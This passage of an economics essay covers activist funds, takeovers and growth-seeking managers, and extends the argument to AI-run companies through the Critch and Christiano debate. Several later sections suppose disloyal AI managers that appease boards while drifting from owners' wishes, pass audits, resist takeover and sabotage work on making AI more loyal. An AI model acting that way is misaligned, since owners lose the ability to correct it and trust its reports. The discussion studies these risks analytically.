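### What happened to the companies

Brav and colleagues collected 1,059 campaigns by 236 funds between 2001 and 2006, mostly from Schedule 13D filings. From 20 days before the disclosure to 20 days after, the targets' shares beat their benchmark by 7% to 8% on average, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. In the year after a fund arrived, average pay for chief executives fell by about $1 million, and their turnover rate rose by almost 10 percentage points compared with similar companies.

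The price seems to have jumped because investors learned that the fund intended to intervene, not just because they were copying a good stock-picker, since the jump was nearly as large when the fund had already disclosed a big holding before its filing. Prices also fell when a fund sold out after a failed campaign, but not after a successful one. Among the funds' demands, calls to sell the company had the largest effect, at about 8.5%, while demands about governance, which included replacing the chief executive, had no statistically detectable effect.

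Martin Lipton, a lawyer who advises boards, argued that activists raise the share price at the expense of the company's future, and challenged researchers to look at what happened after two years. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) did so in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, following about 2,000 interventions from 1994 to 2007 for five years each. Their main measure was Tobin's Q, which divides the market value of a company's shares plus its debt by the book value of both. A higher figure means investors think the company makes better use of its capital. In the year of the intervention, the average target's Q was 0.47 below its industry average, and five years later it was 0.14 below. Return on assets, a measure of profitability, went from 2.5 percentage points below the industry average to 0.4 below.

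These figures don't support Lipton's claim, but they are weaker evidence that activists improved the companies. Within five years, 49% of the targets were no longer public, mostly because somebody bought them, compared with 42% of similar companies that no activist had targeted. The five-year averages therefore cover only about half of the original targets. The targets had also been getting worse before the funds arrived, and some might have recovered anyway.

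deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, tested that possibility on 1,964 interventions from 1994 to 2011. Suppose a company's return on assets falls from 10% to 6% before a fund arrives and then climbs back to 8%. Next to a company that has earned a steady 6% throughout, it has improved by two points. Next to one that also fell from 10% to 6% and also climbed back to 8%, it has not improved at all. When they compared targets only with companies of similar profitability, they found the improvement that earlier studies had reported. Once they also matched the trend in profitability before the intervention, it disappeared.

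The researchers raised a second problem, about how to average the share returns. A plain average gives a company worth $22 million as much influence as one worth $22 billion. By that measure, targets gained 5.9% over two years, but most of the gain came from the smallest fifth, whose average value was $22 million. The other four-fifths returned −1.6%, which was not statistically different from zero. When the researchers weighted companies by value, the long-term gain was not statistically different from zero either.

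The plain average is still useful, since shareholders in tiny companies also need protection from bad managers, but it is a poor guide to the companies that hold most people's savings. On operating performance, deHaan and colleagues have the better comparison, because activists choose companies that have recently performed badly. Their study found no evidence that activists harm shareholders either.

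All three studies measure what happened to companies that activists targeted. But the view that votes discipline managers is mainly about companies that were not targeted, whose managers are said to behave better because they fear a campaign. If that fear led a whole industry to improve, comparing targets with their peers would not show the improvement, and might even make activism look useless.

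### Activists as brokers

Much of the gain from activism seems to come from bids. Greenwood and Schor (2007), in *Investor activism and takeovers*, examined 990 interventions between 1993 and 2006. In 226 of them, the target announced or completed a sale within eighteen months, and these targets' shares beat their benchmark by more than 25%. The targets that stayed independent earned long-term returns that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. deHaan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample, where the 19% of targets that were acquired had a value-weighted return of 26.4% over two years. Companies that changed their chief executive or much of their board had neutral to negative returns.

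Greenwood and Schor found evidence that activists help cause takeovers, rather than simply picking companies that someone was going to buy anyway. They matched each target with companies of similar size, industry and past returns, and the matched companies were less likely to be acquired. They also read the history of each intervention that ended in a takeover, and in the vast majority the activist had helped to bring it about.

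Burkart and Lee offer a theoretical reason for this specialisation. An activist that restructures a company itself runs into the free-rider problem, so arranging a sale is more efficient. The activist can press the board to drop its opposition, and the buyer can then negotiate a merger, which avoids both the free-rider problem and the poison pill.

*Activism Mergers* (Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani, 2017) gives activists more credit. It finds that when a bid for an activist's target failed, the company still improved its operating performance and earned positive long-term returns. This resembles what happened at Phillips and Unocal in the 1980s, and suggests that part of the benefit comes from pressure on managers during the contest.

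Even so, this evidence makes it hard to argue that votes matter *more* than bids. An activist may get a reluctant board to sell, but shareholders receive most of the gain only if someone buys the company. The activist's indifference to growth also matters little if its campaign ends in a sale, because the buyer's managers may want growth very badly. Greenwood and Schor left open whether the buyers overpaid, but doubted it because most paid in cash, and the deals that tend to turn out badly for buyers are those paid for in shares. If the buyers did overpay, some of the gain came from their own shareholders.

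### What campaigns cost, and how activists use AI

Bebchuk and colleagues counted 10 activist Schedule 13D filings by hedge funds in 1994 and 272 in 2007. But campaigns are expensive. *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (Gantchev, 2010) estimates that a campaign ending in a proxy fight cost an average of $10.71 million, and that costs used up more than two-thirds of activists' returns. Since 2021, budgets for the largest fights have reached tens of millions of dollars at ExxonMobil, Disney and U.S. Steel, according to *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025).

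These costs protect the managers of smaller companies. Suppose a fund owns 9% of a $1 billion company and expects its campaign to raise the share price by 7%. The fund stands to gain $6.3 million, which is less than the average proxy fight costs. The company would have to be worth about $1.7 billion for the fund to break even. If AI halved the cost of a fight, the fund could break even on a company worth half as much.

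Activists increasingly relied on AI to identify targets in the first half of 2026, when campaigns about mergers and acquisitions surged, according to a Diligent Market Intelligence report described in Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026). People still choose the demands and argue for them.

The toymaker Mattel is an example of such a campaign. Southeastern Asset Management had pressed it for months to sell itself, after double-digit falls in sales at Fisher-Price and other important parts of the business. By October 2026 Southeastern was considering whether to nominate directors (Goswami, 2026, *Investors eye proxy fight at Mattel*). Mattel's chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, had left to join Skydance, and the shares fell 5% on news of who would succeed him.

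### Who would cast the votes

If AI ran both the company and the activist fund, the fund could find slack more cheaply and draw up a detailed plan for removing it, but it would still own only 5% or 10% of the shares. It would have to persuade the institutions that hold most of the rest, so the outcome would depend on who decided how they voted.

Bids can only hold managers to the standard of the best rival, but shareholders can elect new directors even when no better manager exists. Those directors can order the company to pay out its free cash flow or close a division while keeping the same AI system in place. Human directors would also care about losing their seats, even if the system did not care about losing its position. The universal proxy card lets shareholders remove just the director responsible for overseeing the AI system.

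If people at the institutions still made the decisions, they could compare the two sides' plans without understanding everything the AI systems did, and each side would have a strong reason to point out flaws in the other's plan. But the more persuasive plan might win even if it were not the better one. Institutions would also have to spend more time on contests if cheaper campaigns led to many more of them, and according to Gilson and Gordon, they have little reason to do so.

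Shareholders would be tempted to hand the work of voting to AI. One objection to the case for votes is that voters who rely on AI advice may add no independent check. A milder version of this problem already exists. Many institutions follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote, and these firms can decide a close contest.

Independent judgement can make a shareholder vote much more accurate. Suppose 25 institutions have equal votes, and each has a 70% chance of recognising the better slate. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one adviser that is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right 70% of the time. An AI adviser might well be much more accurate than that, and one that was right 99% of the time would beat the independent humans.

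But that assumes the adviser's mistakes are random. An adviser built on the same model as the company's management might share its preference for expansion and make the same mistake in every contest over expansion. An activist with the better plan could then lose every time. Institutions could lower this risk by using advisers from different developers, or by testing an adviser on past contests whose results are known. Both precautions cost money, and an institution that paid for them would share the benefit with every rival fund that owned the same shares.

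## The case that takeovers replace one growth-seeking management with another

Activists do best when someone buys their target, and the buyer is usually another company run by managers. In the 1960s several economists argued that managers want their companies to grow even when growth costs the shareholders money. If the buyer's managers have the same fault as the target's, the waste continues in a larger company after the takeover.

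### Growing as fast as is safe

Economists had generally assumed that companies maximise profit. Chirat (2020) describes an informal group of authors who rejected this, including William Baumol, Oliver Williamson and Robin Marris. Baumol first proposed that managers maximise sales as long as profits are acceptable, then in 1962 that they maximise sales growth. Marris gave takeovers a central place in his version, set out in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964).

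In Marris's theory, managers want the fastest growth that leaves their jobs safe. They watch the valuation ratio, the company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Some growth raises this ratio because investors expect higher profits. But faster growth eventually means weaker projects, overstretched managers and smaller dividends, and the ratio falls. If it falls too far, a raider can buy the company cheaply and dismiss the managers. The textbook writer Koutsoyiannis (1975) summarises the model as having two limits on growth, the skills of the managerial team and the managers' desire for job security. The desire for job security affects how much profit managers retain, because they have to pay out enough to satisfy shareholders and, according to the teaching note *Marris Model*, avoid building up so much cash that the company becomes a target.

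Suppose a company whose assets have a book value of $100 million would be worth $130 million if it grew by 4% a year, the best rate for its shareholders. At 9% growth it would be worth $95 million, and at 11% only $70 million. A raider could gain $35 million by buying it at $95 million and slowing its growth to 4%. If a bid costs $35 million, including the premium, the managers are just safe at 9%. Because they want growth, they choose that rate, and the shareholders are $35 million worse off than they would be at 4%.

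Suppose every possible raider would also run the company at 9%. None could make it worth more than $95 million, so a raider that had to cover its costs would bid only if the company's value fell below $60 million. The managers could then speed up to 11% without risking a takeover. If the raiders would also run it at 11%, they could not raise its value above $70 million, and the managers could go faster still. The threat of a takeover would not stop them, though lenders, shareholder votes or a shortage of cash might.

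However, a growth-seeking raider may not need to improve the target, because the purchase alone makes the raider larger. At a valuation ratio of 0.7, it can buy assets with a book value of $100 million for $70 million plus a premium, which may be cheaper than building them. A low share price therefore still attracts raiders, which gives managers a reason to keep the price up. Marris's limit still holds in this weaker form, and the target's shareholders still receive a premium. But nobody restrains the target's growth after the takeover, and the raider's shareholders have paid for the purchase. Jensen, who agreed that managers want growth, expected the debt that financed a takeover to restrain the new managers.

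### When the highest bidder is not the best manager

In 1969 the economist Dennis Mueller used similar reasoning to explain conglomerate mergers, in which a company buys businesses in unrelated industries. These mergers offered few obvious savings and little monopoly power. Mueller argued that growth-seeking managers accept lower returns than their shareholders would.

Suppose a well-run company earns $8 million a year. Its shareholders require a return of 10%, so it is worth $80 million to them. A bidder's manager who is content with 7% would value the same earnings at $114 million, and could see $100 million as a bargain. Paying that price would transfer $20 million from the bidder's shareholders to the target's. Someone who owns equal parts of both companies through an index fund would gain nothing and bear a share of the bankers' fees.

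This is a serious problem for Manne's theory, in which companies end up with whoever can run them best. A second bidder might be able to raise the company's earnings to $9 million but insist on a 10% return. It could then pay at most $90 million, so it would lose the auction to the first bidder, which would improve nothing. The company goes to the highest bidder, and a strong desire for size can raise a bid more than skill does.

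The economist Richard Roll argued in 1986 that bidders might overpay even if they don't want growth. Suppose a company's market price is correct and ten potential bidders each estimate its value. Those whose estimates fall below the market price don't bid, so any bid comes from someone who estimated too high. Roll called this the hubris hypothesis because it depends on the "overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuation is correct". He doubted that individual bidders would learn from their mistakes. *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) describes a later study of 1,486 series of acquisitions that supports his doubt, since results got steadily worse as buyers made more acquisitions.

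AI might reduce Roll's problem more than Mueller's. An AI-run bidder could study thousands of other companies' bids and lower its estimates to correct for the tendency to overpay. But a system that valued growth and accepted a 7% return could calculate everything correctly and still pay $100 million for a company worth $80 million to its shareholders.

### Whether size protected British companies

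The Cambridge economist Ajit Singh, whose research on takeovers grew out of work with Marris, tested whether raiders targeted badly run companies. In his 1971 book, he studied several hundred listed British companies between 1955 and 1960, and he added the years from 1967 to 1970 in *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm* (1975). If takeovers weeded out bad managers, investors should have been able to predict fairly well from a company's accounts whether someone would buy it.

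Profitability gave companies very little protection from takeover. Acquired companies were on average less profitable than the survivors and had lower valuation ratios, as the theory predicts, but the two groups overlapped heavily. According to Cosh and Hughes, sorting the companies of the later period by profitability alone would have put a company in the wrong group 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Size was a better predictor in both periods, and the largest companies were by far the safest. An unprofitable company could therefore protect itself better by growing than by becoming more profitable, and the quickest way to grow was to buy other companies.

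Buyers, too, differed from their targets mainly in size. In the later period, the average target was 1.35 standard deviations smaller than the average buyer but only 0.29 less profitable, and the difference in profitability could easily have been chance. Targets' profits had done significantly worse in the two years before the takeover, though, so buyers did not ignore performance. The results of the takeovers are harder to reconcile with discipline. Executives of unsuccessful targets were about as likely to keep their jobs as executives of successful ones. Three years after the takeovers of the 1950s, 77% of the merged companies were less profitable relative to their industries than the two separate companies had been.

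Singh had inferred that buying other companies was a good defence against takeover. Dickerson, Gibson and Tsakalotos (1999) tested this in *Is Attack the Best Form of Defence?*, using data on 2,280 British manufacturers between 1948 and 1970 and 969 between 1975 and 1990. In the earlier period, 57% of the companies that never made an acquisition were taken over, against 25% of those that did. That comparison overstates the protection, because a company taken over in 1950 had little time to buy anything. They therefore estimated each company's risk year by year, allowing for its size, profits, debts and dividends. Making an acquisition still cut the risk of a takeover by 24% in the earlier period and by 33% in the later one, largely because it made the company bigger.

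In the earlier period, acquisitions also lowered the buyer's profitability by 2.9 percentage points a year in the long run. Managers could thus make themselves safer by making acquisitions that hurt the business. This is the best evidence that the threat of takeover can itself reward growth.

Low profits also made a takeover more likely. When profitability fell by one standard deviation, the risk rose by 15% in the earlier period and 21% in the later one. By the later period, medium-sized companies ran the highest risk, so a small company that grew a little may have made itself a more attractive target. Cosh and Hughes report that the same team, in another study of the earlier period, found that paying dividends protected a company from takeover about three times as much as investing in the business did, even counting the extra size that investment brought. Managers seeking that protection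 would have paid cash to their shareholders, as Jensen wanted, but the benefit of dividends had largely gone by the 1970s and 1980s.

These results may not apply fully to American companies. According to Deakin and Singh (2008), in *The Stock Market, the Market for Corporate Control*, companies listed in Britain almost never adopt the takeover defences common in America, so British managers had more need of size as protection. Size also protects less when lenders will finance enormous bids, as they did for Warner. Still, American managers who satisfy the stock market also gain the means to expand, because, as Deakin and Singh point out, a company whose shares are rising can use them to pay for acquisitions.

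### AI-run companies that compete to produce

More recent versions of this position depend less on ambitious managers and more on competition between AI-run companies. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines an economy in which technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The managers find that it can do most of their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers.

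Critch calls the result a "production web". Each company acts roughly as if it were maximising production in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in a large network of numbers that nobody can read, produced by training on productive business practices. People get plenty of cheap goods, but the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

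Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, software replaces the managers first; in another, the engineers; in the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies. All three end the same way because competition rewards faster production. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, and the group arrives whoever is in front. He argues that, similarly, fixing or shutting down one company may not be enough to change where the economy is going.

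Critch does not discuss takeovers, but a takeover changes only one company. Suppose a bidder bought a company in the production web and told its AI system to expand more slowly and pay its owners more. Its rivals would keep reinvesting and might take its customers, until it shrank or returned to its old policy. The main reply is that this could happen only if the AI systems did not serve the people they worked for.

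The story also doesn't show that shareholders would lose. Critch worries about human survival, which a company could endanger while paying excellent dividends. Shareholders lose when a company produces more than it can profitably sell, and it isn't obvious that competition rewards this, since somebody has to fund the losses.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies have served people because they depend on people's work. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because millions of people grow, ship and serve it, and most customers have money because employers need their work. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did that work, companies would depend much less on people, and those that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to those that let AI decide. The takeover market could make this worse. If human checks slowed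 a company down and reduced its profits, its share price would fall, and a bidder could profit by buying the company and removing the checks.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still prosper by owning capital while their influence over the economy shrank. Shares would then matter more to most people than they do now, since wages would no longer provide most of their income.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would be enough to keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly land. Factories and railways then produced much higher returns, and many of the people who built them had started with far less. The aristocrats could in theory have invested in all the new businesses, but it was hard to know which to buy, and many of the best grew out of their own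 profits and needed little outside money.

Even small losses to newcomers add up. If the existing owners captured 99% of the new wealth in each economic generation, their share would fall below half after 69 generations. If they captured 50%, which Millidge thinks is more than they usually manage, their share would fall to about 3% after five. Faster growth would shorten each generation. Millidge expects people to become richer in absolute terms, so they would be losing control rather than wealth.

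This argument matters for takeovers because new companies may never need to sell shares to the public. No outsider can raid a company whose founders, human or AI, keep control of it. Takeovers might then discipline the older companies that people own, while most of the growth happens in the new ones.

The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker than it looks, because the wealth that landowners failed to capture went to other people, whereas Millidge's conclusion requires AI systems to accumulate wealth of their own. As one reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* pointed out on the forum LessWrong, present law gives AI systems no property rights. Another replied that if AI systems served their owners faithfully, people would keep most of the capital, because their AI systems would find and build the new businesses for them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End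 Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a similar forecast that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate.

### Wanting growth and surviving because of it

People who hold this position often claim both that AI managers would want growth and that competition would favour companies that grow, whatever their managers wanted. Either claim could be true without the other.

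Marris's managers had human reasons to want growth, such as pay and status, which might mean nothing to an AI system. The argument that AI managers would also want growth therefore needs another reason. They might acquire the preference in training, if they learned from the records of companies that treated growth as success. The preference would also have to be common among bidders. If one well-funded bidder did not share it, the managers in the earlier example could not safely raise growth to 11%. That bidder could buy the company when it was worth $70 million, cut its growth to 4% and make $25 million after the $35 million cost of the bid, unless growth-seeking rivals outbid it.

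The claim about competition does not depend on such a preference. Imagine 100 companies of equal size, half of which buy other companies whenever they can. Each year, buyers take over 3% of the companies that make no acquisitions. The acquirers' own risk of being taken over is 24% lower, as Dickerson and colleagues estimated for the earlier period. After 22 years, about 26 of the 50 non-acquirers are left, compared with 30 of the 50 acquirers. The acquirers are only slightly more likely to survive, but because they made all the purchases, they control about 74 of the original 100 businesses. A habit of buying companies would spread in this way even if it had started by accident.

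AI could make growth-seeking management spread more reliably through takeovers. A human-run buyer has trouble passing its habits on to the companies it acquires, because their staff have habits of their own. An AI-run buyer could install a copy of its management system the day the deal closed.

This hurts shareholders only if the acquisitions are bad for them. If the companies that grew were the better-run ones, competition would be selecting good managers, as Manne thought. The acquirers must also be able to keep buying, and each overpayment uses up cash or borrowing power, or lowers the value of the shares they would use for the next purchase. The British acquirers seem to have coped with this, since they were less likely to be bought and went bankrupt less often, though few companies in the sample failed. AI-run companies with human shareholders might find it harder, if those shareholders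 had good enough advice to stop funding bad acquisitions. A company with no human owners, as in case (c), would have no such shareholders to persuade and could reinvest everything it earned.

The remedy depends on which claim is right. If the AI managers themselves are growth-seeking, owners can retrain or replace them, and a takeover by a bidder with a better system would help. If competition favours growth whichever system is in charge, a board that installs a more restrained one may only make its company easier to buy. Owners would then need to change the rules under which companies compete, for example by requiring a shareholder vote before any large acquisition.

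## The case that everything depends on whether AI managers serve their shareholders

In a long debate in the comments on Critch's story about the production web, several readers argued that he had blamed the wrong thing. They thought competition alone would not turn the companies against their owners if the AI systems running them were loyal to those owners, and that any disloyalty in the systems was the problem to fix. A loyal AI manager tries to do what its company's shareholders want, even when nobody is checking. AI researchers call such a system aligned.

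### Where the aim of benefiting shareholders would go

Paul Christiano, whose forecast Hanson had disputed, asked why any company would try to maximise production if its AI managers served its shareholders. A company with such managers would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they did. Competition explains all of that, but not why the company would stop paying the proceeds to its owners. Christiano asked where exactly the aim of benefiting shareholders would disappear if every system in the company had it.

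Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not simply explain to the board what was happening. He suggested that either the AI managers had stopped being loyal, or they were loyal but would lose to their rivals if they acted on that loyalty. In the second case, he wanted to know what the trade-off was, and why a company couldn't keep accumulating resources while letting its shareholders decide how to use them.

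Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees, and that boards would give it up for speed. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly and the board corrects it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Critch hinted that antitrust law might prevent the boards from agreeing to stop together.

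Small losses of loyalty could add up. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each unchecked decision preserved 99.99% of a system's loyalty, only about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. But this assumes that the errors compound, and a manager that wanted to serve its owners would look for its mistakes and correct them.

Christiano did not accept that the system Critch described was mostly loyal. He considered an AI manager that keeps its board content while "drifting further and further from what I really want" a standard example of disloyalty. If a system takes its owners' property and will return it only if they check on it every day, the problem is the system's disloyalty rather than the need for daily checks.

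Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard it was to correct the system. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly disloyal to begin with. If it took much of the effort that had gone into training the system, Christiano's description was more accurate. A rule that made every board hold its meetings would solve the easy case, but in the hard case shareholders would need a different system.

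Christiano was right that the story requires disloyal managers, but Critch gave a plausible reason why owners might end up with them. Christiano expected many customers to be reasonably happy with a disloyal system that seemed to do a good job, pleased the board and passed the best audits people could understand. So selling AI systems to boards may not produce loyal ones.

### Whether loyal advisers would give a warning in time

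The researcher Carl Shulman argued that even if companies drifted in this way, governments would find out and stop them. Their own AI advisers, if loyal enough not to lie, would warn them of a coming disaster. The United States, its allies and China already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. There are few enough of them to reach a bargain, and they are rich enough to pay for it. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

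The same reasoning applies to shareholders. A loyal adviser could warn a pension fund that a company had begun to expand at its owners' expense, and the fund could vote against the directors or support a bidder. But the warning would have to reach and convince enough other shareholders to decide the outcome.

Critch thought the drift might be too gradual to alarm anyone. One group of companies would hand over slightly more control and become slightly more productive, others would copy it, and no single step would seem worth a confrontation. Another commenter doubted that leaders would know whether their advisers could predict such a disaster. Leaders might trust a system's forecasts because it was good at other things.

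*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, agrees with Christiano and applies his argument to investment. An owner with a loyal AI system could let it make as much money as possible without oversight and collect the proceeds later. Competition would then put no pressure on the owner to give anything up, because oversight is a competitive disadvantage only for owners who need it. The notes predict that wealth would become highly concentrated, since people who own no shares would lose their wages and receive no profits, but not that everyone would lose control.

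Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly said in an interview that if people own all the AI systems, the profits are still people's income. His guest argued that competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal. How worrying this is depends partly on how fast the race would go.

### How fast pure growth-seekers would win

Critch claimed that companies that use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat companies with other goals. Christiano agreed that they would gain ground, but only very slowly. In his example, the average actor in the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while a human owner saves 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

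The fall would actually be smaller. If everyone earns the same return and growth is proportional to saving, the owner's wealth grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the owner's share has been multiplied by

*G*^(95/99 − 1) = *G*^(−4/99)

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the owner's share falls by 31%, but the owner is still about 6,900 times richer than at the start. The economy would have to grow to about 28 million times its starting size before the owner's share halved.

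This is a good answer to the fear that competition would force companies to reinvest all their profits. A company that paid out 5% when its rivals paid out 1% would fall behind very slowly. But the answer changes if owners spend much more, and Christiano noted that people worldwide now save only about 25% of income. The table shows what would happen to three owners while the rest of the economy saved 99% and grew 10,000-fold.

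| What the owner does | Growth in the owner's wealth | Fall in the owner's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% of income | 6,900-fold | 31% |
| Saves 25% of income | 10-fold | 99.9% |
| Saves 25% at first, then keeps spending the same amount as income grows | 2,700-fold | 73% |

The last owner does far better than the second because a fixed amount of spending soon becomes a tiny part of a growing income. Christiano expected something similar because he thought keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little compared with what the economy could produce.

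The calculation also assumes that human owners earn the same return as everyone else. Critch's boards fall behind because their meetings slow them down, not because they pay dividends. If an owner saved 99% like everyone else but earned a return one-tenth lower because people checked the company's decisions, the owner's share would fall by 60%. A loyal manager would not need those checks. So the calculation shows that loyal AI could keep human owners competitive, but not that owners would get it.

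Finally, it assumes that owners keep their property. A war or confiscation that took a third of an owner's property would do as much damage as the 10,000-fold expansion. Christiano thought insecure property and wars between high-saving and low-saving countries were the most obvious ways this competition could cause harm. Taxes might help the owners, because they usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the four percentage points in the example. Low-tax countries might attract the growth-seekers, but he expected that to be slower still.

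Shulman had argued elsewhere that a patient owner need not fall behind. He imagined two civilisations racing to settle distant galaxies, one that wants only to expand and one that wants to create happy lives. The second can expand almost as fast if it waits until the race is over to create those lives. Hanson agreed, but pointed out that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

A loyal AI manager could likewise reinvest all its profits now and pay its shareholders later. But a disloyal manager could promise to do the same. While both were reinvesting everything, their accounts might look identical, and shareholders would discover the difference only when they asked for their money.

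### What takeovers could add

If all AI managers were loyal, takeovers would still be useful, but shareholders would not need them for protection. A bid could replace a less capable system with a better one, or combine two companies that would save money together. A good bid would meet little resistance, because a loyal incumbent would recommend it and ask the board to cancel any poison pill. A loyal bidder would try not to overpay.

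If all AI managers were disloyal, takeovers could not fix the problem, because even the best rival would be disloyal too. If the target's shareholders reinvested their premium in other listed companies, they would hand it to equally disloyal managers. Heavy debt could still force these companies to pay out some cash, as Jensen argued, but the lasting remedy would be to train better systems.

An AI manager that seems loyal may be serving the company rather than its shareholders. Kulveit replied to the rough notes that AI systems working in large institutions would probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Such a system might try to preserve the company's size and independence, and so resist a takeover as hard as any human chief executive would. Boards would also have to specify what shareholders want, which is not always a higher share price, as a commenter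 on Critch's post pointed out.

### When owners cannot tell which managers are loyal

Takeovers could help most if some AI managers were loyal, others were not, and owners couldn't tell them apart. Takeovers could then replace bad managers with better ones. A shareholder who receives a cash offer above the market price does not need to know whether the bidder's manager is loyal, but the bidder's shareholders do, because they will own the company afterwards.

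Suppose a company is worth 80 to its shareholders under a disloyal AI manager and would be worth 100 under a loyal one. A bidder pays 88 for it and spends 2 on the bid. The bidder's shareholders gain 10 if their own manager is loyal, but lose 10 if it isn't, because the company is still worth only 80. Shareholders who can't tell which kind of manager they have should therefore support such bids only if more than half come from loyal managers.

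That condition could fail even if most managers were loyal. If 60 out of 100 managers were loyal, but the disloyal ones bid twice as often because they wanted their companies to grow, 60 of every 140 bids, or 43%, would come from loyal managers. The bidders' shareholders would then do better to block every bid, including the good ones.

Disloyal managers might also buy well-run companies. If one paid 108 for a company worth 100 and ran it so badly that its value fell to 80, the bidder's shareholders would lose 30, including the 2 spent on making the bid. The target's shareholders would gain 8, and the market would have one fewer loyal manager.

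Jensen's argument about debt suggests a way to discourage them. The bidder's shareholders could refuse to approve a purchase unless the company borrowed to pay for it or committed to paying large dividends. A loyal manager would lose little, since it meant to pay out the cash anyway, but a growth-seeking manager would have much less reason to buy. If disloyal managers then bid only half as often as loyal ones, 75% of bids would come from loyal managers, and the bidders' shareholders would gain an average of 5 per bid.

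This test would give some wrong results. A loyal manager with many profitable projects might refuse to promise large dividends, and a disloyal but patient one might pay them for years to gain control of more companies.

Rival AI systems might also be better than people at spotting disloyalty. A bidder's system could search a company's record for projects that made sense only if its manager valued growth for its own sake. It might catch problems that the audits Christiano worried about had missed, although a hostile bidder would have only public information. Loyal managers could help by opening their records to any prospective bidder, which would make refusal suspicious.

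It is unclear how long such a mixture would last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a middling level of loyalty may be unstable, because people will set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more loyal. Each generation will be more loyal than the last if those systems are loyal enough to try, but the work will fail if they are disloyal enough to sabotage it. Warner's takeover took more than a year, so if loyalty were settled either way within a few years, takeovers would have time to replace managers at only a few large companies.

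The notes also describe how the mixture could persist. Around twenty developers and hundreds of smaller firms might compete to sell AI systems, and customers might prefer systems that flattered them and helped them get ahead of others. Careful investors would then have to rely on partly disloyal systems to keep up. Boards would have little reason to pay for a more loyal system unless shareholders noticed the difference or a bidder threatened to buy the company and install one.

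## Whether takeovers of human-run companies have removed bad managers

A board that fears a takeover might pay for a more loyal AI system, but only if such fears change what boards and managers do. Economists have been testing whether they do at human-run companies since the 1970s. The evidence is less favourable to takeovers than Manne's argument implies, and some of the best-known results have held up poorly.

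### How badly run the targets were

Takeovers do remove managers. *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover* (Martin and McConnell, 1991) examines 253 successful tender offers for American companies between 1958 and 1984. In the five years before the offer, an average of 9.9% of the targets changed their top manager each year. In the roughly 14 months from the announcement to the first anniversary of the takeover, 41.9% did.

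Martin and McConnell compared each target's share returns with those of its industry, from four years before the offer to three months before it, to see whether the managers who left had been doing badly. At 141 companies the top manager left within two years of the takeover, and these companies had trailed their industries by 15.4%. The gap widened to 21.3% when they excluded normal retirements, moves to senior jobs at the buyer and unexplained departures. The 112 companies that kept their top manager had done about as well as their industries.

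The 141 companies had done roughly as well as expected compared with the whole stock market, because their industries were booming. Comparing them with their industries is fairer, since a manager deserves no credit for a boom that lifted every competitor. But all 253 targets together trailed their industries by only 6.6%, which could have been chance. Bidders seem to have bought a fairly ordinary set of companies and then replaced the managers of the weaker ones. Whether the target's managers had resisted also made little difference. The top manager left within about a year of 42.5% of hostile takeovers and 41.3% of friendly ones.

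Franks and Mayer (1996), in *Hostile takeovers and the correction of managerial failure*, studied successful hostile bids in Britain from 1985 and 1986. There were 33 such bids, according to a review by Agrawal and Jaffe (2002), *The Disciplinary Motive for Takeovers*. Many directors left after the takeovers, and the buyers restructured the companies. But over the five years before the bids, the targets' share returns had not differed significantly from those of similar companies that did not merge. Franks and Mayer concluded that hostile takeovers do not discipline managers, though with 33 companies they could easily have missed a moderate difference in returns.

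Another British study, *Ownership structure, managerial turnover and takeovers* (1998), found that hostile targets had lower profits and share returns than friendly targets, and that more of their executives were forced out. Both studies could be right if friendly targets were doing better than the average company.

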